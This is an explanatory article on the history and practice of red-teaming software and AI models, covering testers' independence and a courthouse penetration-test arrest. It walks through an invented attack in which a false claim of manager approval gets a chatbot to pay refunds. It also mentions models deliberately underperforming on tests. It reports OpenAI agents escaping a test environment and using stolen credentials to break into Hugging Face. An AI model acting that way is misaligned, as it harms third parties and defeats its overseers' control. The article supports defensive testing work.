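# Red-teaming and adversarial testing of software and AI systems

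## What adversarial testing is and where it came from

Adversarial testing means trying to make a system fail in order to learn how it fails. The testers have the owner's permission, and they report what they find so that the owner can change the system before an attacker exploits the same failure or a user runs into it by accident. Armed forces and software companies have worked this way for decades. Developers of large AI models have done so since about 2022, usually calling it "red teaming".

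A red team is a group of people, or software, that acts as a system's opponent, while a blue team defends the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a red team as a group authorised to simulate attacks on an organisation's systems, according to WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026). Without that authorisation, many of the same actions would be crimes.

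Testers look for flaws, which are any defects that can cause harm. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. Much of the work is penetration testing, in which testers are authorised to try to break into a system within a limited time and report how they got in. Companies also run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for flaws that meet published conditions.

### How it differs from other kinds of checking

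SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter in a standard guide to software engineering, describes testing as checking whether a system behaves as expected on a finite set of cases, chosen from a usually infinite number of possible ones. Ordinary testers mostly choose cases that represent the system's intended use, while adversarial testers choose the ones most likely to break it and use the result of each attempt to choose the next.

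Capability evaluation measures what a system can do, often with a benchmark: a fixed set of questions or tasks, the same for every system, so that people can compare the scores. A benchmark can be entirely about harm. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, describes one with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories, among them hate, violent crime and self-harm. Its prompts stay the same whatever the model answers, though, and a red team's do not. The red team pays for that freedom. Two exercises that used different attacks on different models are hard to compare, as Ofcom points out. (Ofcom also counts red teaming as one type of "model evaluation", so the vocabulary overlaps more than the activities do.)

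An audit checks whether a system or organisation meets a standard written beforehand. A famous standard in computer security is the US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, which set out classes of security up to a top class called A1. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, date its final form to 1983. A system can meet every requirement of such a standard and still fall to an attack that the standard's writers didn't anticipate. Some audits also check that adversarial testing took place, because the standard requires it. The payment-card industry's security standard, for instance, requires regular penetration tests.

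### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours of red and blue teams to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union.

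In *Red Teaming*, Sandoz (2001) drew on experience leading the red side in a US military experiment on finding and destroying mobile missile launchers. The red team ran the missile force and devised counters to the blue side's attacks. Sandoz describes a red team as "not a scripted opponent but an adaptive adversary", valuable because it forces the blue side to improve its ideas or drop them.

The term "red teaming" has never had a settled meaning. In *Red Teaming*, a US Army monograph, Longbine (2008) found people using it for role-playing an adversary, for assessing vulnerabilities and for analytical techniques that improve intelligence estimates. Software security practitioners kept the first two uses, but Majumdar and colleagues think they lost the habit of questioning a plan's assumptions before building anything.

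Computers became a target for red teams in the 1960s, when time-sharing arrived. A time-sharing system let several people use one machine at once from separate terminals, so one user's data sat in the same memory as another's. RAND tried to bypass the security controls of some early systems on the government's behalf. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, a panel advising the US Air Force could report by 1972 that such groups, then called "tiger teams", had succeeded whenever they tried.

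*Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) describes one of these early penetration tests in detail. The Air Force wanted a single computer at the Pentagon to serve users at every level of clearance, and its candidate was an operating system called Multics. The test found weaknesses in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. Karger and Schell judged Multics unfit for open use by people with different clearances, but significantly better than its contemporaries and good enough for a restricted setting that held only secret and top secret material. They also warned that a tiger team can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that none do.

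Software engineers outside security were reaching a similar view of testing. LIMSWiki's *Software testing* credits Glenford Myers with separating testing from debugging in 1979, and with the idea that a successful test case is one that detects an undiscovered error. In the chapter that appears online as O'Reilly's *The Psychology of Testing*, Myers calls it "upside-down" to define testing as showing that a program works. He argues that a tester should assume the program contains errors and run it to find them. He reasons that people steer towards their goals, often without noticing, so a tester who hopes to see the program work will tend to choose inputs on which it does.

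Taken literally, Myers's definition makes every test that finds nothing a failure. *Testing*, a set of lecture slides from Old Dominion University, calls that "a bit silly" once a large number of tests have run without trouble. The objection is reasonable, because a long clean record gives an owner some evidence that the software works. The definition is more useful for choosing tests than for scoring them.

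Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, opened the work to the public in October 1995 by offering prizes for bugs in the trial version of Navigator 2.0. Only the first person to report a bug could win, and a severe security bug earned $1,000, according to Newsbytes' *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995). At least one similar offer had already appeared, in a magazine advertisement, but few companies had copied it, and a Netscape spokesperson believed the contest was the first of its kind. Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* (2021) says such rewards really took off nine years after Netscape's contest, when Mozilla began paying $500 for critical security bugs. By the early 2010s, programmes at Google, Facebook and similar firms had made the bug bounty a normal part of the profession, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues.

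Adversarial testing of AI predates ChatGPT. In October 2020, Microsoft and the research organisation MITRE, with 11 partners, released a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. But the practice became widely known only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Majumdar and colleagues recall that hardly anyone in AI without a military or security background had heard of red teaming at the time of the release. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

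In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, and gave "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example. Testing for such outputs is very different from breaking into a computer. One security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that people in the field say work on fairness or ethics is "not really red-teaming".

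### What changes when the system is an AI model

Most red teaming of language models consists of writing prompts and reading the responses. It usually targets a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its output. An input that gets past them is called a jailbreak. Singh and colleagues observe that people who call this work "adversarial" sometimes mean imitating someone malicious and sometimes mean any test under extreme or unexpected conditions, including tests for bias or factual mistakes that need no attacker. One practitioner complained to them that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users."

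Software testing methods carry over to AI less neatly than the vocabulary does. A conventional program that crashes on a given input will usually crash on it again. A language model typically picks each word, or piece of a word, at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. SWEBOK notes that the input alone may not be enough to specify a test of a complex, nondeterministic system. A single failure shows that the failure is possible, but testers have to repeat the prompt to learn how often it happens or whether the model refuses consistently.

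Deciding what counts as a failure is also harder. A programmer can often compare a program's output with a specification, but the same paragraph from a chatbot may be harmless to a nurse and dangerous to a teenager, and people disagree in good faith about what is hateful or unfair. Singh and colleagues cite the pictures Google's Gemini produced in February 2024 of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. Observers traced them to a hidden step that added words about diversity to users' prompts, so that a request for pictures of chief executives, for example, would not return only white men. The step made sense for that kind of request but gave absurd results when applied to the soldiers. Because it was meant to fix an earlier problem, the case is a reason to test fixes as hard as the original system.

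Repair also differs between conventional software and language models. The Old Dominion University slides distinguish a failure, an occasion on which a program behaves wrongly, from a fault, the defect in the code that caused it. Debugging traces the failure back to the fault. With a language model, the tester sees the failure, but there is often no line of code to correct, because the behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical values set during training. Developers can instead train the model further, change its instructions or put a filter around it. In Ofcom's example, a model lets deliberately misspelled prompts through, and its owner responds by updating the list of prohibited prompts. This blocks the listed spellings, but others may still get through.

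Some of this is familiar from software security. Karger and Schell already held that patches could not make the operating systems of their day secure, and that only a redesign would. Unlike people who test AI models, though, they could point to the instructions in Multics that let them in.

### An example: a chatbot that issues refunds

In an invented example, an online shop has a support chatbot built on a language model. The chatbot can call a refund function, a small piece of ordinary code that sends money back to a customer. Shop policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. After that, a manager has to approve the refund and enter the approval in the order record.

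The chatbot has already handled all 200 of the developers' scripted requests correctly. The shop now asks a two-person red team to attack it. They begin with a threat model, a description of who might misuse the system, with what means, and why. Here the attacker is a customer with a genuine order and no technical skill who wants money the shop does not owe. They also agree on the scope, meaning the systems and kinds of harm that the test covers. It includes only a copy of the shop with made-up orders and a dummy payment account. The shop will accept any refund that goes through against the policy as a find, meaning a demonstrated failure.

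One tester asks for a refund on a £180 coffee machine that arrived 70 days ago. The chatbot declines and cites the 30-day rule. The tester complains and rephrases the request, but the chatbot still refuses. The tester then says that a manager agreed to the refund by phone yesterday. The order record shows no such approval, but the chatbot issues the refund.

The testers repeat the conversation 20 times from the start, and the money goes out in 7 of them. If they had tried the line only once, they would have had about a 65% chance of missing the flaw, and with three attempts about a 27% chance (0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65). Their report contains the full conversations, the chatbot version, the order data and the count of 7 in 20, so the developers can reproduce the result. The shop rates the severity as high because any customer could do this and the money leaves at once.

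The developers first add a sentence to the chatbot's standing instructions, telling it not to take a customer's word for an approval. On a retest, the old wording succeeds in 1 of 20 attempts. The testers then change the story slightly and succeed in 4 of 20. The new sentence has made one version of the trick less reliable but has not fixed the flaw.

So the developers change the refund function instead. It now looks up the delivery date and any approval in the order record, and it rejects any payment the policy does not allow, whatever the conversation contains. The model is still as easy to mislead as before, but the developers could fix the problem in the code around it. If the testers had tried the model alone, with no refund function attached, they would have seen only a polite message agreeing to a refund, and they might well have ignored it. Majumdar and colleagues argue along these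 lines for testing whole systems, and they also want developers to check that a fix introduces no new problems.

The testers run two versions of the story 20 times each. No refund is paid, but in 5 of the 40 conversations the chatbot still tells the customer that one is on its way. The developers make the confirmation message depend on the function's result. Then they rerun the original 200 requests and find that 6 legitimate refunds now fail, because the courier never recorded a delivery date for those orders and the function treats a missing date as an old one. They send those cases to a member of staff and run everything again. This time the system handles all 200 ordinary requests correctly, and none of the 40 attacks gets a refund or a false promise of one. The shop keeps the attacks to repeat whenever it changes the model.

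## Who does the testing and how independent they are

The shop in the refund example controlled almost every part of its own test. It chose the testers, agreed on the scope, built the copy they attacked and decided what counted as a find. That works well for a shop that wants to repair its chatbot, but it is less useful to a customer who wants to know whether the chatbot is safe, since the shop could also have ended the test early or kept the report to itself.

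AI developers are in the same position with more at stake, and they use several kinds of testers. How far outsiders can rely on the results depends mostly on who picks the target, how much access and time the testers get, who pays them, and who can withhold the results. The usual terms are roughly as follows, though contracts differ widely.

| Tester | Who chooses the target | Access and time | Who pays | Who can hold back the result |
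|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | The employer | The widest access, on the employer's release schedule | The employer | The employer |
| Hired firm | The client | Whatever the contract allows, for a fixed period | The client | Usually the client |
| Automated attacker | Whoever runs it | Whatever the operator has | The operator | The operator |
| Invited experts | The developer, with suggestions from the experts | Selected versions of the model, often before release | The developer | The developer, for anything confidential |
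| Open crowd | The organiser sets the rules and participants pick their attacks | Usually what any user sees | The organiser, often through prizes | The organiser, until a participant goes public |
| Government institute | The institute and the developer, by agreement | Often versions from before release | Taxpayers | The developer, for its secrets, and the government |
| Non-profit evaluator | The evaluator and the developer, by negotiation | From a few days to several months | Donors, the developer or both | The developer, for its secrets and sometimes for more |

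### In-house teams and hired firms

An in-house team can start testing before anyone outside knows a model exists, and its members can ask the engineers how the model works. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) suggest using internal testers for an early look that guides later outside testing, and for cases where trade secrets or legal limits keep outsiders away.

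Microsoft's in-house red team has tested more than 100 products. The team's paper, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., 2025), advises testers to start from what a system can do and where people will use it. The team found that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics, because simple prompt tricks often work. In the team's experience, software allows more testing, but people still have to supply expert knowledge, familiarity with other cultures and a sense of how an answer might affect someone in distress.

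An employer can easily overrule its own team, though, and has little reason to publish how often it does. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws instead on interviews with 17 people in China who test generative AI or do closely related work. The researchers used the first two interviews to refine their questions, so most of the study's counts are out of 15. Of those 15, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked on government projects and two for firms that test other companies' systems. Most were young, and more than half had under a year's experience.

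Eleven participants said testing happens after developers have built the software, and four said it happens just before public release. A serious problem found that late can mean redoing work the company thinks is finished. One engineer tested an app that lets shoppers try on clothes and make-up virtually. Early results did not meet Apple's App Store requirements, which put the team under a lot of pressure, and she mentioned a running joke that the product director and the red team are always on opposite sides.

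In several organisations, the same people did both red-team and blue-team work. One tester described planning and running attacks, writing up the results and recommending fixes. This arrangement suits a small team and gets findings to the right engineer quickly. But it can also narrow what testers try, making them less effective adversaries even when no manager interferes. Another participant said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs related to that training and become less creative.

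Managers narrowed the work as well. One participant's team at a social media company divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. An outside expert on a government project wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat terms from a list of four to five thousand sensitive ones. An engineer at an e-commerce company said it aimed to be the second-least compliant in the industry because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

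The red teams were often small and junior. One government project set six junior testers against 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns, who probably could not have delayed a launch.

Testers from outside firms face this pressure too. One of the two study participants who worked for such firms recalled that by the fifth day of a test, his boss was hinting that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. The other had tested weather-prediction software and managed to pause the sensors that fed it. When his team made the system report fictitious weather disasters, leaders at first thought the reports might make good social media promotion, but they later ordered the team to stop attacking. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which lay in the system's basic design.

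A firm that wants another contract has a reason to take such hints, whatever the terms of its current contract. But these are two people's recollections, and Ren and colleagues recruited some participants through recommendations. The study cannot show how common this behaviour is, in China or elsewhere, but it does explain how a company can run a red-team exercise, truthfully announce it, and learn little from it.

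### Automated attackers

An automated attacker is software, usually another language model, that writes attacks on a target. Often a second program grades the answers. OpenAI combined automated and human testing for DALL-E 3, an image generator. Ahmad and colleagues report that human testers first found gaps, such as prompts that produced misleading or sexually explicit images. OpenAI then had its language model GPT-4 generate many more prompts of the same kinds, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused each one or rewrote it enough to satisfy company policy.

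Eleven of the 15 testers who spoke to Ren and colleagues had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One said that a person still had to review some content because software could not judge it. A few used AI for particular tasks. The tester whose boss wanted the blue team to win needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to feed into a system but found little online, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each good example in many ways. His colleagues adopted the method, and he credited it with letting the red team take the lead in exercises that the larger blue team had dominated.

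Mulla and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed attempts on 30 challenges at Crucible, a website where people compete to break language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although only about 5% of users automated their attacks. Users chose their own methods, and people who can write attack software are probably better than average at these challenges anyway, which may explain some of the gap.

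The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. A Crucible challenge has a definite solution, and a program can try thousands of inputs until one works. The testers in China often had to decide whether a paragraph would harm a teenager or mislead an elderly person, and trying more inputs does not help with that decision. Models have also improved since both studies, so the testers' complaints about particular tools are probably more out of date than their complaints about managers.

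Automation does not by itself make testing more independent, because a developer that runs an automated attacker still chooses the target, the grader and when to stop.

### Invited experts and open crowds

OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues describe a process that starts with a threat model and the company's open questions about the system being tested. OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities, because they have seen the system's early results and know its likely capabilities. They then choose testers to suit those priorities, considering profession, education, age, gender, location and languages. The priorities for GPT-4 included natural science, cybersecurity and whether the model might act autonomously or seek power, while those for DALL-E 3 emphasized misleading images and bias. The testers can add priorities once they start.

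The company also chooses which version of the model the experts see, and each choice has a drawback. A version without safeguards helps to show what the model can do, but the public will not use that version, and the failures experts find in it may no longer occur by release. A nearly finished version lets experts attack the safeguards, but it may still lack the monitoring and enforcement of the live service. Only the released product has all of these protections, and by then users are already exposed to any flaws.

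Invited experts do find problems. They found "visual synonyms" that got sexually explicit images past DALL-E's defences, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. In tests of GPT-4o's speech feature, the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice.

OpenAI's staff sort the examples that testers submit, decide which ones break existing policies and, where no policy applies, decide whether to write one. Ahmad and colleagues hope that using independent experts will reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. This is partly right, because outside experts don't have a launch date to meet, but OpenAI chooses them and can decline to invite them again. Ahmad and colleagues also note a conflict on the testers' side, since early access can give them an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

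An open crowd gives the company less control over the testers. The organiser of a contest or bug bounty chooses the system and sets the rules, but doesn't choose each attack. Participants usually see what any customer sees, and they can take as long as they like within the contest. The organiser can reject a report, but can't easily keep a failure quiet when anyone with an account can reproduce it. Whether a participant may safely publish is a legal question. But the crowd normally starts testing late, and it rarely gets to see the model without safeguards or read its internal reasoning.

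One company in Ren and colleagues' study added users to its team of professional testers, but it recruited only especially aggressive ones. Few of the red teams in the study drew on any research into ordinary users, and when the interviewers asked whom the work was meant to protect, the answers were vague.

### Non-profit evaluators and government institutes

Some organisations exist mainly to evaluate other people's models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, concentrates on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers. Governments have also set up institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both formerly called AI Safety Institutes.

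In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed outside testers for its o3 model, including METR, Apollo Research, a company called Pattern Labs and both government institutes. OpenAI gave its outside assessors early versions as well as final release candidates. A government institute does not need the developer's money, which removes one source of pressure, but like a non-profit it has generally depended on the developer's agreement to see a model before release.

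OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives more detail on the terms for outside testers. For GPT-5, testers in cybersecurity and biology received versions with and without safeguards. Several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, because a model may deliberately do badly on a test and its answer alone may not show this. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and promises that no payment depends on the results.

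The same post includes extracts from the contracts. One requires assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and treats the output of an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. Another gives more freedom to non-commercial research on publicly available versions, and generally ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, and it cites reports by METR and Apollo Research that were published after such reviews. But the approval clause, as quoted, does not limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse, so assessors have to trust it to use the power only for those purposes.

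In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), testers complained that even this access was shrinking. Some said they had far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and had a cap on usage, so they could not finish large evaluations in time. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, said these problems arise because developers grant access voluntarily and evaluators "have to stay on their good side."

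The testers who described the shorter windows are anonymous, and Axios gives no figures for particular models, so it is hard to say how widespread the change was. The article also includes no developer's reply about time. In a post eight months earlier, OpenAI said it had supplied private information, or models without safeguards, where a critical safety question called for them. This does not answer the complaint about time, because a tester with three days may not get far even with the best access.

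A longer testing window before release would also miss some of the danger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, before any public release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of an exercise designed with this in mind. Participating developers gave METR their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for launches. The exercise addressed the timing problem, but each developer received a private report and then approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.

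### The Hugging Face investigation and the dismissals at OpenAI

Hobbhahn's argument already had an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for information they needed for a task.

OpenAI let METR investigate, with help from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports friction inside the company over how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, said he had worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry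 and made Korbak the technical contact.

Three investigators had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, and they acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Even so, the report METR published in late August showed the public how large the incident had been.

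Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. All three disputed the company's reasons.

The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, had published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, saying that a new technique made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Balesni told the Journal that OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of those messages had been set to disappear. Greenblatt denies being the source.

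OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its 9 October statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), refers to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers have described, and denies that the company has ever fired anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told NPR the violations happened more than once and went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that nobody had approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

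The researchers give a different account. Korbak says a manager told him, but did not put in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. He had shared a proposal with Greenblatt, but says he had permission to discuss it with him and had removed company secrets first.

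Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. METR was not the deciding issue. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and had recently opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, and the conversations the researchers describe left few written records. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Both accounts could be partly true if the company took its rules about channels seriously and the researchers reasonably thought their contacts were part of their jobs.

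The effect on outside testing depends less on who is right than on whether employees will still talk to evaluators. An evaluator with a few days on site needs them to point out what is missing from the documents. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. In their letter to OpenAI, the three asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and to specify how staff may work with them. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz, who mostly sides with the researchers in his commentary *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it.

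### Assessors inside the company

On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". He was following Anthropic, a rival developer. Anthropic has since announced a deal that gives METR staff office space, hardware and internal tools. It has also told employees to share information with them, with exceptions that include the designs of its models.

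OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the largest disclosed team, six people working inside OpenAI for four months on whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and will set its own priorities. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

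Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published the fullest terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks, from early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. They can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI covers computing costs but pays Transluce nothing else. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. It may ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. An unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disputes.

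Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argued that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors examine. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

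OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The critics are right on that point, and the new programme is narrower than the one Altman described in September.

It still improves on the contract extracts of a year earlier in one respect, which is that readers will often be able to tell where information has been withheld, even if they can't see the information itself. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce will list what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

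Conversations with staff are harder to account for. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but no list of refusals will include an employee who decides, after October, that it is safer not to approach the assessors at all.

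## How a test is planned, authorised and kept within limits

The agreements at OpenAI mostly concern what assessors may see and publish. Testers also need rules, before the first attack, about what they may do to a system. A full plan identifies the opponent to imitate, sets the scope, specifies which version of the system to test, records the owner's permission and names the people who can stop the test. Much of this is paperwork and easy to rush. Testers have been jailed because of gaps in it, and in 2026 such gaps contributed to AI models acting on the systems of organisations that had no part in the test.

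### Deciding what to test

Ahmad and colleagues suggest building an AI threat model around one question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" One sentence answered it for the refund chatbot, but a general-purpose model needs an answer for each area of testing, and the wording affects what testers look for. In cybersecurity, for example, they suggest asking whether a model makes attacks meaningfully faster, cheaper, more accurate or less dependent on expertise. A model that explains a well-known attack about as well as a textbook gives an attacker some help but hardly changes the danger. To tell whether the danger has grown, testers need to compare what a person can do with the model to what the same person could do with, for example, a search engine.

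The scope, which is based on the threat model, lists what testers may and may not do. For a penetration test, it usually names particular computers or buildings, the permitted techniques and the hours of work. A test of an AI model also needs a list of harms and, if the model can act on its own, a list of the tools and outside services it may use. Developers sometimes keep the scope loose deliberately. OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when it wants to explore new risks, and sets topics, threat models and a reporting format when it wants structured results. Open-ended testing is more likely to find unexpected problems, but the developer can't easily say afterwards what the testers covered.

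Planners also choose which version of the model to test. An early snapshot can also be hard to use and may understate what the finished model can do, and the developer may need separate equipment to keep it running. Testers with a direct programming connection can send thousands of prompts, while those using the consumer product see what users will see. Ahmad and colleagues also describe special platforms that display several answers side by side. They note that a screen built for labelling data leads to narrow tasks, whereas a ChatGPT-like window encourages exploration. A filter that exists only in the consumer product will not show up in a test over the direct connection, so readers of a report need to know how testers reached the model as well as which model they tested.

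OpenAI's instructions to testers may describe the model's known abilities and limits, its existing safeguards and the risks the company most wants examined. Telling testers about the safeguards saves time but gives them knowledge that an ordinary attacker would lack, so planners should state in the plan which kind of attacker the testers are meant to imitate.

Finally, the plan lists what testers should record. OpenAI usually asks for the prompt and response or the whole conversation, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for it. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose a standard form that adds the system involved, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and, for bad outputs, how often they appear. To calculate that frequency, testers need to log failed attempts too, as the shop's testers did. A complete log also protects testers. If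 the shop's website had crashed that afternoon, its testers could have shown what they were doing at the time.

### Permission and the Iowa courthouse arrests

A penetration tester may use the same methods as a burglar, but has permission from someone with the right to give it. Good intentions don't replace permission, partly because anyone caught inside a building can claim to have them. The owner also knows things that a well-meaning stranger does not, such as which other systems depend on the one under attack, and will have to pay if it breaks. With notice, the owner can make backups and have staff ready.

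Permission for a test must come from someone with the authority to give it, cover everything the testers do, and be easy to verify at any hour. A 2019 test in Iowa had problems with all three requirements.

Iowa's court administration hired Coalfire, a security company, to test its buildings and computers. The contract let the testers pose as staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020). It did not let them force doors open or try to subvert alarms. Coalfire sent Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn. In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the two men recall that a trooper came across them at one state building, checked their authorisation and let them carry on.

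Early on 11 September they reached the Dallas County courthouse and found a door unlocked. They closed it, opened it again with a tool and set off the alarm. Then they waited for the police, as their procedure required. They showed the deputies a letter that described the job and listed state employees who could confirm it. The deputies phoned some of the people on the list and seemed satisfied.

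The county sheriff, Chad Leonard, then arrived. He thought that using a tool on the door broke the rule against forcing doors, and he said the men had tried to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denies. One contact on the letter did not answer the phone, and another said he didn't believe the men had permission for physical break-ins. The two testers were charged with burglary and possessing burglary tools, and spent nearly 24 hours in jail before their release on $100,000 bail.

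The letter was genuine, but the parties had left several matters unsettled. The court system used the courthouse, but the state owned some things there and the county owned others. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, said his company had not understood this. The client had asked Coalfire not to warn the local police and had not warned them itself. Court officials said they had not expected anyone to test the buildings outside business hours, but De Mercurio and Wynn say the client specifically asked for covert entry after hours. The Associated Press (2019) reported that an outside law firm that investigated for the court system concluded there had been misunderstandings.

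Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them on 30 January 2020. The two men sued the county and the sheriff, who agreed on 21 January 2026 to pay $600,000 to settle the case. Their lawyer announced the terms. *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026) calls the affair a turf war between the sheriff and the state courts. The testers say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised. They have good grounds for saying that the courts' administrators hired them to do it, but no judge ruled on whether the state could give permission for a building that the county partly controlled.

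People in the trade disagreed about who was to blame. Chris Nickerson, who founded another testing firm, blamed Coalfire for poor planning and contract management. He said testing firms have to teach customers about these pitfalls, for example by asking whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agree. McAndrew said Coalfire would probably insist in future on telling the police before it tested a public body. Until then, a list of internet addresses to test, supplied by the client's chief security officer, would normally have been enough for Coalfire. He now wondered when a lawyer should also read the contract.

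Telling the police in advance makes a test slightly less realistic, but one senior officer can usually know about it without spoiling the test, unless the police response is being tested too. Iowa's courts went further when the state's chief justice issued new rules for testing, according to KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*. De Mercurio and Wynn complain that the restrictions that followed their arrest sharply limit the kind of testing that had exposed the weaknesses.

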